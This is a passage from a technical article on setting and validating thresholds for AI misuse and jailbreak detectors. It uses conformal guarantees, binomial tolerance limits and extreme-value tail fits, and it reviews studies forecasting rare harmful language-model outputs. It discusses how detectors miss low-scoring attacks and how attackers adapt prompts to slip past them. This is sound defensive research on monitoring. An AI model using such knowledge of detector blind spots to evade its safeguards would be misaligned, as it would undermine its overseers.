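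Testing the threshold on new attacks adds more random variation. If the developer sets the threshold at the fourth-lowest of 40 scores and then measures recall on 40 fresh attacks, the standard deviation of the measured recall is 6.5 points. A result of 85% would be unremarkable and wouldn't mean the developer had made a calibration mistake.

### A stricter rule

A high-probability guarantee limits the share of calibration sets that give too low a recall. The developer chooses a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, as before, and also a permitted chance of failure $\delta$. The threshold is the $k$-th lowest attack score, where $k$ is the largest number that satisfies

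$$\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\binom{n}{j}\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{n-j} \le \delta$$

The left-hand side is the chance that recall falls below $1-\alpha$. With 40 attacks, a 90% target and $\delta$ = 5%, the lowest score qualifies as the threshold because its chance of failure is $0.9^{40}$, or 1.5%. The second-lowest has an 8.0% chance of failure and doesn't qualify, so the developer has to use a threshold that catches every calibration attack. As with conformal thresholds, ties don't weaken the guarantee.

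The value of $k$ depends only on $n$, $\alpha$ and $\delta$, so the developer can calculate it before looking at any scores. The same 40 attacks can therefore both set the threshold and support a claim about its recall, without a separate test set. The guarantee fails if the developer instead compares several thresholds and picks the one with the most convenient false positive rate.

A developer who wants that freedom needs a bound that holds for every threshold at once. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality provides one by limiting how far a sample's distribution can differ from its population's. With 40 attacks and 95% confidence, the guaranteed recall is 19.4 percentage points below the recall measured on the calibration set. A threshold set at the lowest attack score would then have a guaranteed recall of 80.6% instead of 92.8%.

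#### The minimum number of attacks

If the lowest score doesn't qualify, no higher one can. The rule therefore needs enough attacks for the lowest score to work, which means $(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta$, or

$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

rounded up to a whole number. This is the calculation behind the lower limit for a detector that misses nothing, solved for the sample size.

| Recall target | Average guarantee | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
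|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 95% | 19 | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 98% | 49 | 114 | 149 | 228 |
| 99% | 99 | 230 | 299 | 459 |

A developer with 40 attacks can guarantee 90% recall with 95% confidence, but can't guarantee 95% recall even with 90% confidence. Having more attacks than the minimum needed for a guarantee allows a higher threshold. For 90% recall at 95% confidence, the developer can set the threshold at the second-lowest attack score with at least 46 attacks, the third-lowest with 61 and the fourth-lowest with 76.

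These numbers depend on the exact binomial formula. Vovk also gives a simpler version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value. For 90% recall with 95% confidence, the simpler version requires 170 attacks instead of 29.

#### Independence matters more here

The average guarantee requires only exchangeable attacks, but the Beta distribution also requires them to be independent. In the extreme case described earlier, where each family's scores are nearly identical and new attacks come from new families, the chance that a threshold at the lowest score gives recall below 90% would be $0.9^5$, or 59%, instead of 1.5%. Real families are less uniform, so the true chance should lie between these two figures.

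### The umbrella algorithm and tolerance limits

Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, turned this rule into a general procedure for classifiers. Neyman–Pearson classification, named after two founders of statistical testing, keeps one type of error below a fixed limit and then makes the other as rare as possible. They called their procedure an umbrella algorithm because it works with any classifier that produces scores:

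1. Set aside half of the examples from the class whose errors matter most.
2. Train the classifier on the other half, together with all the examples from the second class.
3. Score the examples that were set aside and sort the scores.
4. Use the binomial formula to choose which of these scores becomes the threshold.

The algorithm limits what statisticians call the type I error. In its original form, this is the share of "class 0" examples that score above the threshold, so if class 0 is benign traffic, the algorithm controls the false positive rate. To control missed attacks, the developer makes attacks class 0 and counts from the lowest score instead of the highest. Tong, Feng and Li point out that the labels are arbitrary, and their own examples include rare and costly events such as mass killings. (Readers who check their minimum sample sizes should note that two are swapped. A 10% error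 limit with 95% confidence requires 29 examples, and a 5% limit with 90% confidence requires 45.)

A simulation compared the umbrella algorithm with common practice on 1,000 datasets of 1,000 points each, with a 5% limit on the error. Choosing the threshold that met the limit on the sample kept the true error below 5% in only about half of the datasets. Five-fold cross-validation did no better, because it is also designed to meet the limit only on average. The umbrella algorithm kept the true error below 5% in at least 95% of the datasets, as intended.

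Step 1 is difficult for a developer who also needs attacks for training. If 20 of the 40 attacks went to training, only 20 would be left for setting the threshold. Even a threshold at the lowest of those 20 scores would have a 12% chance of giving recall below 90%, so the developer couldn't guarantee 90% recall at 95% confidence. The detector in the running example was trained on other data, so all 40 attacks can be used to set the threshold.

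Vovk traces this mathematics to tolerance limits, which Samuel Wilks studied in 1941 and Henry Scheffé and John Tukey developed further in the 1940s. A tolerance limit is a value that at least a stated share of a population exceeds (or stays below), with a stated confidence. For example, an engineer who breaks 59 randomly chosen parts can be 95% confident that at least 95% of all such parts are stronger than the weakest one tested. Kirkpatrick, a statistician at the manufacturer Bendix, published tables of the sample sizes needed when the lower limit is the $m$-th smallest value in the sample.

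In an early report for the US National Bureau of Standards, Proschan distinguished tolerance intervals that contain a given share of the population on average from those that contain at least that share in a stated proportion of samples. Conformal thresholds give the first kind of guarantee, and the umbrella algorithm gives the second.

### Recent work on small calibration sets

*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem in engineering, where fast models approximate slow simulations of, for instance, the airflow around an aircraft. Engineers need a range of likely error for each prediction, and they often want separate ranges for different parts of the aircraft. Even a large dataset can leave few calibration points for each part, much as 40 attacks leave only eight per family.

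Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues propose replacing the average guarantee with

$$P(C \ge C_{\min}) \ge 1-\delta$$

where $C$ is the share of new cases that fall within the predicted range and $C_{\min}$ is the lowest acceptable share. They derive the Beta distribution of $C$ and search for the lowest-ranked calibration error that satisfies the condition. For a detector, $C$ corresponds to recall, and the method gives the stricter rule above.

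The test used simulated errors from a known distribution, with 10,000 calibration sets at each of two sizes. With 100 calibration points and a 90% target, the ordinary conformal method's coverage fell below 90% for about 46% of the sets (the Beta formula gives 45%) and below 86% for about 10%. The new method raised coverage across the whole distribution, so that at least 95% of the sets reached 90%. With 1,000 points, the ordinary method's coverage varied much less, and the two methods converge as the calibration set grows.

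The simulation confirms the formula but provides no evidence about real data, because it drew every error independently from the same distribution. The guarantee is also less new than the paper suggests, since Vovk proved an equivalent result for conformal predictors in 2012. The paper's practical contributions are software that works with an existing conformal prediction library and a way to calculate what an existing threshold guarantees. For example, a developer who has already set the threshold at the fourth-lowest of 40 attack scores can claim a recall of at least 81.7% with 95% confidence.

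Zwart (2026) arrives at a similar correction in *Conformal Tradeoffs* and also examines how often a threshold meets its target on the next 100 inputs, which is closer to what a developer sees day to day. In simulations with 100 calibration points, a 90% target and a permitted failure rate of 10%, the ordinary conformal rule fell short 41% of the time and the corrected rule 9.6%. A correction based on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality fell short only 0.04% of the time, which is far more cautious than the 10% limit requires.

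### What the stricter guarantee costs

A lower threshold flags more benign inputs, and how many more depends on how far the lowest-scoring attacks fall below the rest. In the running example, suppose as before that three of the caught attacks score between the 15th- and 16th-highest-scoring benign prompts and that the second-lowest attack ties with the 300th. Suppose also that the lowest attack ties with the 600th.

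| Guarantee | Threshold | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 90% recall on average | 4th lowest | 0.75% |
| 85% recall with 95% confidence | 3rd lowest | 0.75% |
| 90% recall with 90% confidence | 2nd lowest | 15% |
| 90% recall with 95% confidence | Lowest | 30% |

Moving from the average guarantee to the strictest one multiplies false positives by 40, because a single unusual attack sets the threshold. The resulting rate, 30% of harmless prompts refused, is too high for any service. Lowering the recall target to 85% avoids the increase entirely here, because both missed attacks then fall below the threshold. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues likewise suggest relaxing the target or the confidence when the result is too cautious. However, the stated confidence applies only if the developer chooses between these options before seeing the attack scores.

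Real applications involve similarly severe trade-offs. Tong, Feng and Li applied their algorithm to forecasts of state-led mass killing, using 6,365 observations, only 60 of which preceded a mass killing. They suggested limiting missed killings to 20%, with 90% confidence, for political scientists willing to accept false alarms in up to 40% of the other cases.

The drawback was smaller in Zwart's test on Tox21, a collection of chemicals with known toxicity results. The classifier could give one label or, when unsure, both "toxic" and "not toxic". The stricter rule made it give both somewhat more often, raising the average number of labels from 1.41 to 1.54. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz correction raised the average to 1.78.

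The difference between the two guarantees shrinks as the sample grows. For a 90% target with 95% confidence, the stricter rule uses the fifth-lowest of 100 attack scores, while the conformal rule uses the tenth-lowest. With 1,000 attacks, the stricter rule uses the 85th-lowest score and the conformal rule uses the 100th-lowest. The stricter rule's average recall is then 91.5%, only 1.5 points above the target.

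### When the average guarantee is enough

A developer who recalibrates every month with new attacks draws many calibration sets, and the good and bad months tend to balance out. The same is true of a company that runs dozens of separately calibrated detectors and cares about total missed attacks. Both want to control average performance, which the average guarantee describes. But that guarantee is a poor basis for a public claim about one detector with one threshold, or for a safety policy that requires a minimum recall.

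Vovk concludes that people with small samples have to settle for the average guarantee or give up formal guarantees. For 90% recall at 95% confidence, that applies to anyone with fewer than 29 attacks.

Developers have little reason to settle for a guarantee that holds only on average over calibration sets when the prompts are benign. In the running example, the threshold is the 20th-highest of 2,000 benign scores, and there is about a 47% chance that its actual false positive rate is above 1%. Raising the threshold to the 13th-highest score reduces that chance to below 5% and lowers the average false positive rate to 0.65%. The only additional attacks the classifier misses are those that score between the two thresholds.

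Developers with too few attacks can also assume a shape for the score distribution. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018) developed this approach in *Neyman-Pearson classification* after considering a lung cancer dataset with only 31 patients in the rarer group. Without such an assumption, a 5% error limit with 95% confidence required 59. Their method assumes that the measurements in each group follow a normal distribution and calculates the threshold from the estimated means and covariances. It has no minimum sample size, but its guarantee depends on the assumption being correct. Attack scores that cluster by family are unlikely to follow a normal distribution, and a sample of 40 contains too few low scores to check whether the lower tail fits.

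## Extreme-value estimates of the score tails

Two thousand benign scores contain very little information about a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000. On average, only 0.2 of them would exceed the threshold with that rate, and even a threshold at the highest score has an expected false positive rate of about 1 in 2,000. Forty attacks are also too few to locate a threshold that misses 1% of attacks, since the conformal rule needs 99 for that target. A developer who wants either threshold has to collect more data or extrapolate.

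Extrapolation requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution. Tong, Xia and colleagues assumed that all their measurements were normally distributed, but extreme-value theory requires an assumption only about the tail. Hydrologists use it to estimate the size of a once-a-century flood from less than a century of records.

### Peaks over threshold

In the most common method, peaks over threshold, the developer picks a high cut-off $u$ and keeps only the scores above it, called exceedances. They fit a distribution to how far these scores exceed $u$, then use it to calculate the score that the desired share of inputs would exceed, which becomes the detector's threshold. The cut-off $u$ is lower than this threshold and only determines which scores enter the fit.

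The method works because the tails of many different distributions look alike. As Belzile and Davison explain in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (2026), under mild conditions the exceedances of a high enough cut-off approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

$$P(S-u > y \mid S>u) \approx \left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here $S$ is the score, $\sigma$ is a scale that describes how far scores typically extend beyond the cut-off, and $\xi$ is the tail index. If $\xi$ is zero, the right-hand side becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$, an exponential tail. If $\xi$ is positive, the tail is heavier and very high scores are more common. If $\xi$ is negative, the tail ends at a maximum score, $\sigma/|\xi|$ above the cut-off.

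If a share $p_u$ of benign prompts score above the cut-off, the threshold for a false positive rate of $\alpha$ is

$$t_\alpha = u + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{p_u}{\alpha}\right)^{\xi}-1\right], \qquad \text{or } u+\sigma\ln\frac{p_u}{\alpha} \text{ if } \xi=0$$

Developers usually estimate $\sigma$ and $\xi$ by maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed exceedances most probable. Extreme-value estimation is already common in anomaly detection, and *FourStat* (2026) cites a 2017 paper by Siffer and colleagues on this use.

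### Choosing and checking the cut-off

A high cut-off leaves few exceedances to fit, and a low one includes scores that don't belong to the tail. Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 ways to choose the cut-off. Several use the fact that if the generalized Pareto distribution holds above $u$, it also holds above any higher cut-off $v$, with the same $\xi$ and a scale of $\sigma + \xi(v-u)$. A developer can therefore refit the distribution at a series of cut-offs and check that the estimates of $\xi$ stay roughly constant.

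Another check plots the average distance by which scores above $v$ exceed it. For $\xi$ below 1, this should be a straight line:

$$E(S-v \mid S>v) = \frac{\sigma+\xi(v-u)}{1-\xi}$$

The line is flat for an exponential tail and slopes upwards for a heavy one. The developer can also run a goodness-of-fit test such as Anderson–Darling, which compares the fitted distribution with the observed exceedances.

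These checks examine only the scores in the sample, so a curve can match those scores well and still be wrong far out in the tail. For example, the normal distribution's tail index is zero in the limit, but Belzile and Davison note that it approaches this limit so slowly that fits to normal data give a negative $\xi$ in practice.

Belzile and Davison suggest a minimum of about 20 exceedances. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) describes a detector that uses the highest 2% of scores and requires at least 30 such scores. With 2,000 benign prompts, the highest 2% would be 40 scores.

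### A 1-in-10,000 threshold from 2,000 benign prompts

Suppose the developer converts the benign scores to logits, $\ln(s/(1-s))$, which reverses the logistic function and removes the limits at 0 and 1. They choose a cut-off that 100 of the scores, or 5%, exceed, and the fit gives a scale of 1 logit and a $\xi$ of zero. The threshold for a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 is then 6.2 logits above the cut-off, because $\ln(0.05/0.0001) = \ln 500 \approx 6.2$. If the cut-off were a score of 0.5, the threshold would be a score of 0.998.

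The estimate of $\xi$ has a standard error of approximately

$$\frac{1+\xi}{\sqrt{\text{number of exceedances}}}$$

which is 0.1 here. Two standard errors either side gives a range for $\xi$ from −0.2 to 0.2. With the scale held at 1, the threshold could be anywhere from 3.6 to 12.3 logits above the cut-off. If the tail really is exponential, a threshold at 3.6 would have a false positive rate of about 0.14%, which is 14 times the target. A threshold at 12.3 would flag fewer than one benign prompt in 4 million and could miss many attacks.

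The scale is also an estimate, but its error tends to offset the error in $\xi$, because a sample that gives too high an estimate of $\xi$ usually gives too low an estimate of the scale. Belzile and Davison saw the practical effect in summer rainfall records from Padua. As they moved the cut-off, the maximum-likelihood estimate of $\xi$ varied considerably, while the estimated 100-year rainfall hardly changed.

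A rough way to allow for this is to keep the average exceedance at 1 logit, which makes the scale 0.8 when $\xi$ is 0.2 and 1.2 when $\xi$ is −0.2. The table gives thresholds in logits above the cut-off. Its last column shows the false positive rate at the low end of the adjusted range if the true tail is exponential with a scale of 1.

| Target false positive rate | Estimated threshold | Range with the scale held at 1 | Range with the scale adjusted | False positive rate at the low end |
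|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.9 | 2.7 to 5.9 | 3.3 to 4.7 | 0.19% |
| 0.01% | 6.2 | 3.6 to 12.3 | 4.3 to 9.9 | 0.07% |
| 0.001% | 8.5 | 4.1 to 22.5 | 4.9 to 18.0 | 0.04% |

For a 0.1% target, the fitted tail is useful. A threshold set from it would have a true false positive rate between about 0.04% and 0.19%, whereas a threshold at the second-highest benign score could have a rate from 0.01% to 0.28%. The fit is more precise because it uses 100 scores instead of two. For a 0.01% target, the fitted threshold's rate could be seven times the target, and for a 0.001% target, nearly 40 times.

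There is also less evidence from real detectors at the lower rates. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026), which uses peaks over threshold to monitor data streams for contamination, tests false alarm rates of 1% and 0.1%, but not rates below one divided by the sample size.

### Errors that the standard error leaves out

The standard error formula assumes a large sample. In small samples, the maximum-likelihood estimate of $\xi$ can be biased even when the generalized Pareto distribution is exactly right. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020) describes estimates that are strongly skewed towards low values, with a median that rises as the sample grows. If the estimate of $\xi$ is too low, the extrapolated threshold is generally too close to the cut-off, so the detector raises more false alarms than the developer intended.

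The fit sometimes fails because the likelihood has no local maximum, which *Elemental unbiased estimators for the Generalized Pareto tail* (2013) notes can happen with small samples and negative tail indices.

*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) calls an extreme-value threshold "a fitted operating point, not a certified false-alarm guarantee". To validate such a threshold, a developer has to account for how they chose the cut-off, dependence between scores, and changes in traffic after calibration.

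### A 1% miss rate from 40 attacks

The same method works for missed attacks if the developer reverses the sign of the scores, which makes the lowest-scoring attacks the exceedances. With a cut-off just above the four lowest scores, $p_u$ is 10%. If the scale is 1 logit and $\xi$ is zero, the threshold for a 1% miss rate is $\ln 10$, or 2.3 logits, below the cut-off.

With four exceedances, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.5, so $\xi$ could be anywhere from −1 to 1. The threshold would then be between 0.9 and 9 logits below the cut-off. Even this range is rough, because the standard-error formula is unreliable with so few points and doesn't apply when $\xi$ is −0.5 or less.

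Assuming an exponential tail removes the uncertainty in $\xi$ but not in the scale. Four exceedances that average 1 logit are compatible with a true scale from about 0.5 to 3.7 logits, which puts the threshold between 1.1 and 8.5 logits below the cut-off. With a threshold 8.5 logits below, the detector might flag most harmless traffic. The calculation also treats the four attacks as independent, but in the running example the two lowest-scoring ones belong to the same family.

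Using more exceedances would mean including less extreme scores. Twenty would be half of the 40 attacks, too large a share to treat as a tail. To get 20 exceedances from the lowest 10% of scores, the developer would need 200 attacks.

In *Extreme Binary Classification*, Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026) aim for a miss rate well below $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of positive examples. At such rates, the umbrella algorithm can do no better than place the threshold at the most extreme example. Their method moves the threshold beyond that example by a safety margin, which they estimate from roughly the $\sqrt{n}$ most extreme scores (six or seven would be used for 40 attacks). On four real datasets, the method compared favourably with existing ones.

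The margin depends on two assumptions. The first is that the tail isn't heavy, because a heavy tail could require a margin so large that the classifier would never label anything negative. The second is that the tail approaches the generalized Pareto shape quickly, which rules out some common distributions such as the log-normal. Gruffaz and colleagues describe their analysis as an optimistic scenario.

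Both assumptions are hard to defend for jailbreaks. A light lower tail means attacks quickly become rarer as their scores fall, but attackers look for prompts that score low and reuse the ones that work. A sample of 40 is also too small to reveal a heavy tail.

### Zhou's protocol for tail estimates

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, shows how a small sample can produce a convincing but false result. Zhou tested whether $\xi$ could distinguish language models with similar average toxicity. Four open-weight models each completed 30,000 prompts from the standard RealToxicityPrompts test set, and the Detoxify classifier scored each completion's toxicity from 0 to 1.

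Before the main runs, Zhou fixed five conditions for comparing the tails of two models:

1. Their mean scores are practically the same.
2. Their averages among the highest-scoring tenth of completions are practically the same.
3. Each model has enough exceedances, by default at least 500.
4. An Anderson–Darling test does not reject the generalized Pareto fit for either model.
5. Moving the cut-off by two percentage points changes each estimate of $\xi$ by less than 0.05.

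To count as different, the models also needed non-overlapping confidence intervals for $\xi$ and estimates more than 0.10 apart. The conditions on averages matter only for comparisons, but a developer fitting a single benign tail can use the other three conditions.

#### An effect that disappeared

In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou added random noise to one model's internal representation of its input. The estimate of $\xi$ rose from 0.69 without noise to 0.97 with moderate noise, and the fit passed the Anderson–Darling test at every noise level. With 30,000 prompts, the two estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, so the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009.

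The pilot had 100 exceedances per condition, as in the benign example above. With that many exceedances and $\xi$ near 0.8, the difference between two estimates of $\xi$ has a standard error of about 0.26, so the gap of 0.28 could easily be sampling error. The goodness-of-fit test could not detect this imprecision, because a distribution can fit 100 points well even when $\xi$ is badly estimated.

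#### Scores that can't exceed 1

Even the estimates from 30,000 prompts were misleading. With the cut-off at the 95th percentile, the estimates of $\xi$ for the four models ranged from 0.91 to 1.21, which would mean very heavy tails, although no score can exceed 1. The Anderson–Darling test rejected the fit for three of the four models. For Mistral-Nemo, moving the cut-off to the 99th percentile changed the estimate from 1.21 to −1.01. About 14% of the scores above that cut-off were between 0.9 and the upper limit of 1.

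To fix this, Zhou converted the scores to logits, as in the benign example. With the cut-off at the 99th percentile, all four fits then passed the test and $\xi$ was between −0.18 and 0, so the heavy tails had come from the 0-to-1 scale.

Many misuse detectors also produce scores between 0 and 1, so developers should fit the tail on the logit scale. For a detector like the Gemini probes, they can use $z$, the number the probe computes before applying the logistic function. Saving $z$ also avoids the problem that a score rounded to exactly 1 has no finite logit.

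#### Trying several cut-offs

After the conversion, Zhou compared every pair of models at five cut-offs, from the 95th to the 99th percentile. One pair appeared to differ, with a gap of 0.139 in $\xi$, but only at the 97th percentile. For one of the two models, the estimates of $\xi$ had a standard deviation of 0.168 across cut-offs, which is larger than the gap, so the result failed the stability condition. A developer who tries several cut-offs and keeps the one with the most convenient threshold is likewise relying on a result that may hold at only one cut-off.

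No pair met all the conditions at any cut-off, but this is weak evidence that the tails are the same. Only one pair had similar enough averages to compare, and its estimates differed by 0.095, just under the required 0.10. The final comparison also used the 99th percentile, which leaves about 300 exceedances per model, fewer than the protocol's minimum of 500.

Converting scores to logits doesn't guarantee a good fit. Zhou also scored the completions by their improbability under another language model, a measure with no upper limit. The Anderson–Darling test rejected the fit for every model at all three cut-offs reported, apparently because the highest scores came from a mixture of unusual texts such as computer code and website boilerplate. The highest-scoring benign prompts for a misuse detector could be a similar mixture of, say, security homework, crime fiction and medical questions.

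#### How many exceedances are enough

Zhou derives a minimum sample size from the standard error of $\xi$. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\Delta\xi$ between two tails at the usual 5% significance level, each needs at least

$$2\left(\frac{2.80\,(1+\xi)}{\Delta\xi}\right)^2$$

exceedances. The table assumes that $\xi$ is near zero and that 5% of prompts exceed the cut-off.

| Difference in $\xi$ | Exceedances per model | Prompts per model |
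|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 |
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 |

In simulations with a true difference of 0.15, Zhou's stricter rule needed between 1,000 and 1,500 exceedances to reach an 80% success rate, compared with 698 from the formula.

For a single benign tail, the same standard error implies that estimating $\xi$ to within 0.05 at 95% confidence takes about 1,540 exceedances, or 31,000 benign prompts. With that many prompts, a developer no longer needs to extrapolate to a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, because a threshold at the highest of 29,956 benign scores has a rate below that with 95% confidence. Collecting more benign prompts is therefore usually better than fitting a tail.

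### Extreme conformal prediction

If more data aren't available, a developer can use a cautious estimate of the threshold instead of the best one. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025) developed this approach in *Extreme Conformal Prediction* for risks such as floods, where the required error rate may be too low for ordinary conformal prediction. They fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the calibration scores and use the upper end of a confidence interval as the threshold.

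To limit the false positive rate to $\alpha$, the developer can split the permitted error in half. They calculate a confidence interval for the score that a share $\alpha/2$ of benign prompts exceed, choosing the confidence level so that the interval misses the true score with probability at most $\alpha/2$. They then set the threshold at the interval's upper end. A new benign prompt can exceed this threshold only if it belongs to that highest-scoring share or the interval missed the true score, so the chance of a false alarm is at most $\alpha$.

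Such an interval can be very wide. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, the developer needs a 99.995% confidence interval for the 1-in-20,000 threshold. In the benign example, a standard normal approximation puts the interval's upper end about 14 logits above the cut-off, compared with 6.2 for the simple estimate. If the cut-off were a score of 0.5, a detector using that upper end as its threshold would flag only scores above 0.999999.

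Pasche and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with between 1,000 and 10,000 calibration points, of which the highest 5% were exceedances. The simple estimate often gave too many errors when the calibration set was small. They compared three kinds of confidence interval:

- **Profile likelihood** keeps every value of the threshold that some reasonably well-fitting distribution supports. It was the most cautious and met the target in nearly every setting.
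- **The bootstrap** always gave a finite answer but fell slightly short of the strictest targets.
- **The delta method**, the normal approximation used above, also fell slightly short and was unstable in small samples.

With 1,000 calibration points and the strictest target, 1 error in 100,000, the software failed to find the upper end of the profile-likelihood interval in up to 85% of runs. Pasche and colleagues recommend the bootstrap when this happens. *Profile Likelihood Intervals for Quantiles in Extreme Value Distributions* (Bolívar, Díaz-Francés and Ortega, 2010) also found profile-likelihood intervals better than symmetric ones, which tended to underestimate extreme values. It used samples of 25 to 100 maxima, each the highest value in a block of data.

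Pasche and colleagues also tested the method on real data. They predicted upper limits for the next day's flow of the river Aare in Bern, using ten years of records for calibration and the following 38 for testing. For the strictest targets, ordinary conformal prediction gave infinite limits, while the new method gave finite limits that the flow exceeded no more often than intended.

The guarantee holds only on average, and only if the confidence interval is valid, which depends on the generalized Pareto approximation and on having enough exceedances. With four low-scoring attacks, a developer cannot construct an interval reliable enough for a 1% miss rate.

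### SPADE, a detector with a fitted tail

*Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues, 2025) presents SPADE, a method for rejecting suspicious images. SPADE uses the image classifier's internal representation to measure how far each training image is from its near neighbours of the same class. It fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest of these distances and rejects a new image whose distance would be extreme for its predicted class. Fitting the distribution requires no examples of attacks.

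SPADE has a guarantee against adversarial images, which an attacker creates by slightly altering a normal image so that the classifier mislabels it. With a chosen probability, SPADE rejects such an image unless the alteration is larger than a calculated minimum. This assumes that small changes to an image change its internal representation only a limited amount. If the representation can change abruptly, the minimum falls towards zero and the guarantee becomes useless. The guarantee also doesn't cover jailbreaks that rewrite a whole prompt, since they aren't small alterations.

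SPADE raised many false alarms even with its tail model. At the threshold that caught 95% of adversarial images, it rejected an average of 54% of normal images in one dataset and 53% in another. A simpler detector that used the distances without fitting a tail rejected 54% and 56%. Atienza and colleagues acknowledge that these high rates suggest SPADE is too cautious.

### Forecasting the worst query

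Extreme-value methods can also estimate how a model will behave when it has far more users than testers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to it shows a particular harmful behaviour. A query that doesn't elicit the behaviour in testing may still have a small chance of doing so, and among enough queries, one may have a large chance.

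They convert each elicitation probability $p$ to a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$ and assume that high scores have an exponential tail, which corresponds to $\xi = 0$. The logarithm of the share of queries scoring above $\psi$ is then a straight line, $a\psi + b$. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one query in $n$ exceeds is

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

where $a$ is negative, and converting $\psi_n$ back to a probability gives the forecast for the worst of $n$ queries.

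For example, suppose the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability $p$ of 0.0001% and the one-in-1,000 query has a probability of 0.1%. Each tenfold increase in queries then halves $-\ln p$. The forecast is 3.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 18% for the worst of 100,000.

#### Accuracy of the forecasts

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each. In most tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, because this takes much less compute than sampling many answers and judging them. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

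The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 2 means the forecast was typically wrong by a factor of 100. The log-normal method fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of just the highest ten.

| Queries in the test | Error from the ten highest scores | Error of the log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 500 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

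Overall, the extreme-value forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The log-normal forecast was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. Jones and colleagues report that 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten. Since most forecasts were fairly close, the large average errors must come from a minority that were very wrong.

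In a smaller test, they sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key piece of harmful information. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. However, the elicitation probabilities were higher in this test, which left less room for errors of several orders of magnitude.

The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may violate this assumption by adapting their queries to the model. They also warn that a line fitted to ten points is sensitive to which queries happened to be in the test.

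#### Why this isn't a detector threshold

An elicitation probability describes the model that answers a query, but a detector's threshold applies to the detector's own scores. The forecast doesn't show whether the most dangerous query in a million would score very high or very low on the detector, so a developer can't use the forecast to determine the detector's recall or false positive rate.

The two uses also tolerate different amounts of error. A developer may still be able to use a forecast that is wrong by a factor of ten to decide that a model needs more safeguards before release. The same error in a false positive rate could mean 1,000 false alarms a day instead of the expected 100.

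#### More direct measurements

Jones and colleagues usually tracked a single harmful answer, which can miss other wordings of the same information. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that a model gives any answer an automated judge labels harmful. They alter the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling and can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

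They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording matter a great deal. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4 model, a simple paraphrase raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 0.15%.

Angell and colleagues then used estimates for 30% of 7,725 paraphrased queries to accurately predict the worst case among the rest. But the set contained 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests. If they split the paraphrases at random, as their description suggests, nearly every request appeared in both parts. The test would then show that the method works for new wordings of known requests, which is easier than predicting the risk from new requests. The method also requires access to the model's weights, a reliable judge and future queries that resemble the tested ones.

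*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) avoids extrapolation by generating more extreme prompts in stages. Its method, RareTrap, samples 1,000 prompts, keeps the 10% with the most extreme results, and creates variations of these that are at least as extreme. It repeats this until enough prompts reach the target. When the target was an answer of at least 20,000 tokens from Claude Sonnet 4.6, this took three rounds, after which 33.5% of the prompts reached it. The estimated probability was therefore $0.1^3 \times 0.335$, or about 1 in 3,000.

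That probability applies only to the artificial distribution from which RareTrap draws its prompts. Changing the small language model that defines this distribution changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the results as a way to compare models under the same conditions and caution against reading them as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

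## Intervals when attacks come in families

The 40 attacks come in five families of eight, but most of the intervals so far treat them as independent trials. An interval that accounts for the families is usually wider.

### Correlation and the design effect

Write 1 for each attack that the detector catches and 0 for each one it misses. The within-family correlation, $\rho$, is the share of the variance in these outcomes that comes from differences between families:

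$$\rho = \frac{\text{variance between families}}{\text{variance between families} + \text{variance within families}}$$

If $\rho$ is 0, knowing an attack's family doesn't help predict whether the detector will catch it. If $\rho$ is 1, the detector catches either all of a family or none of it.

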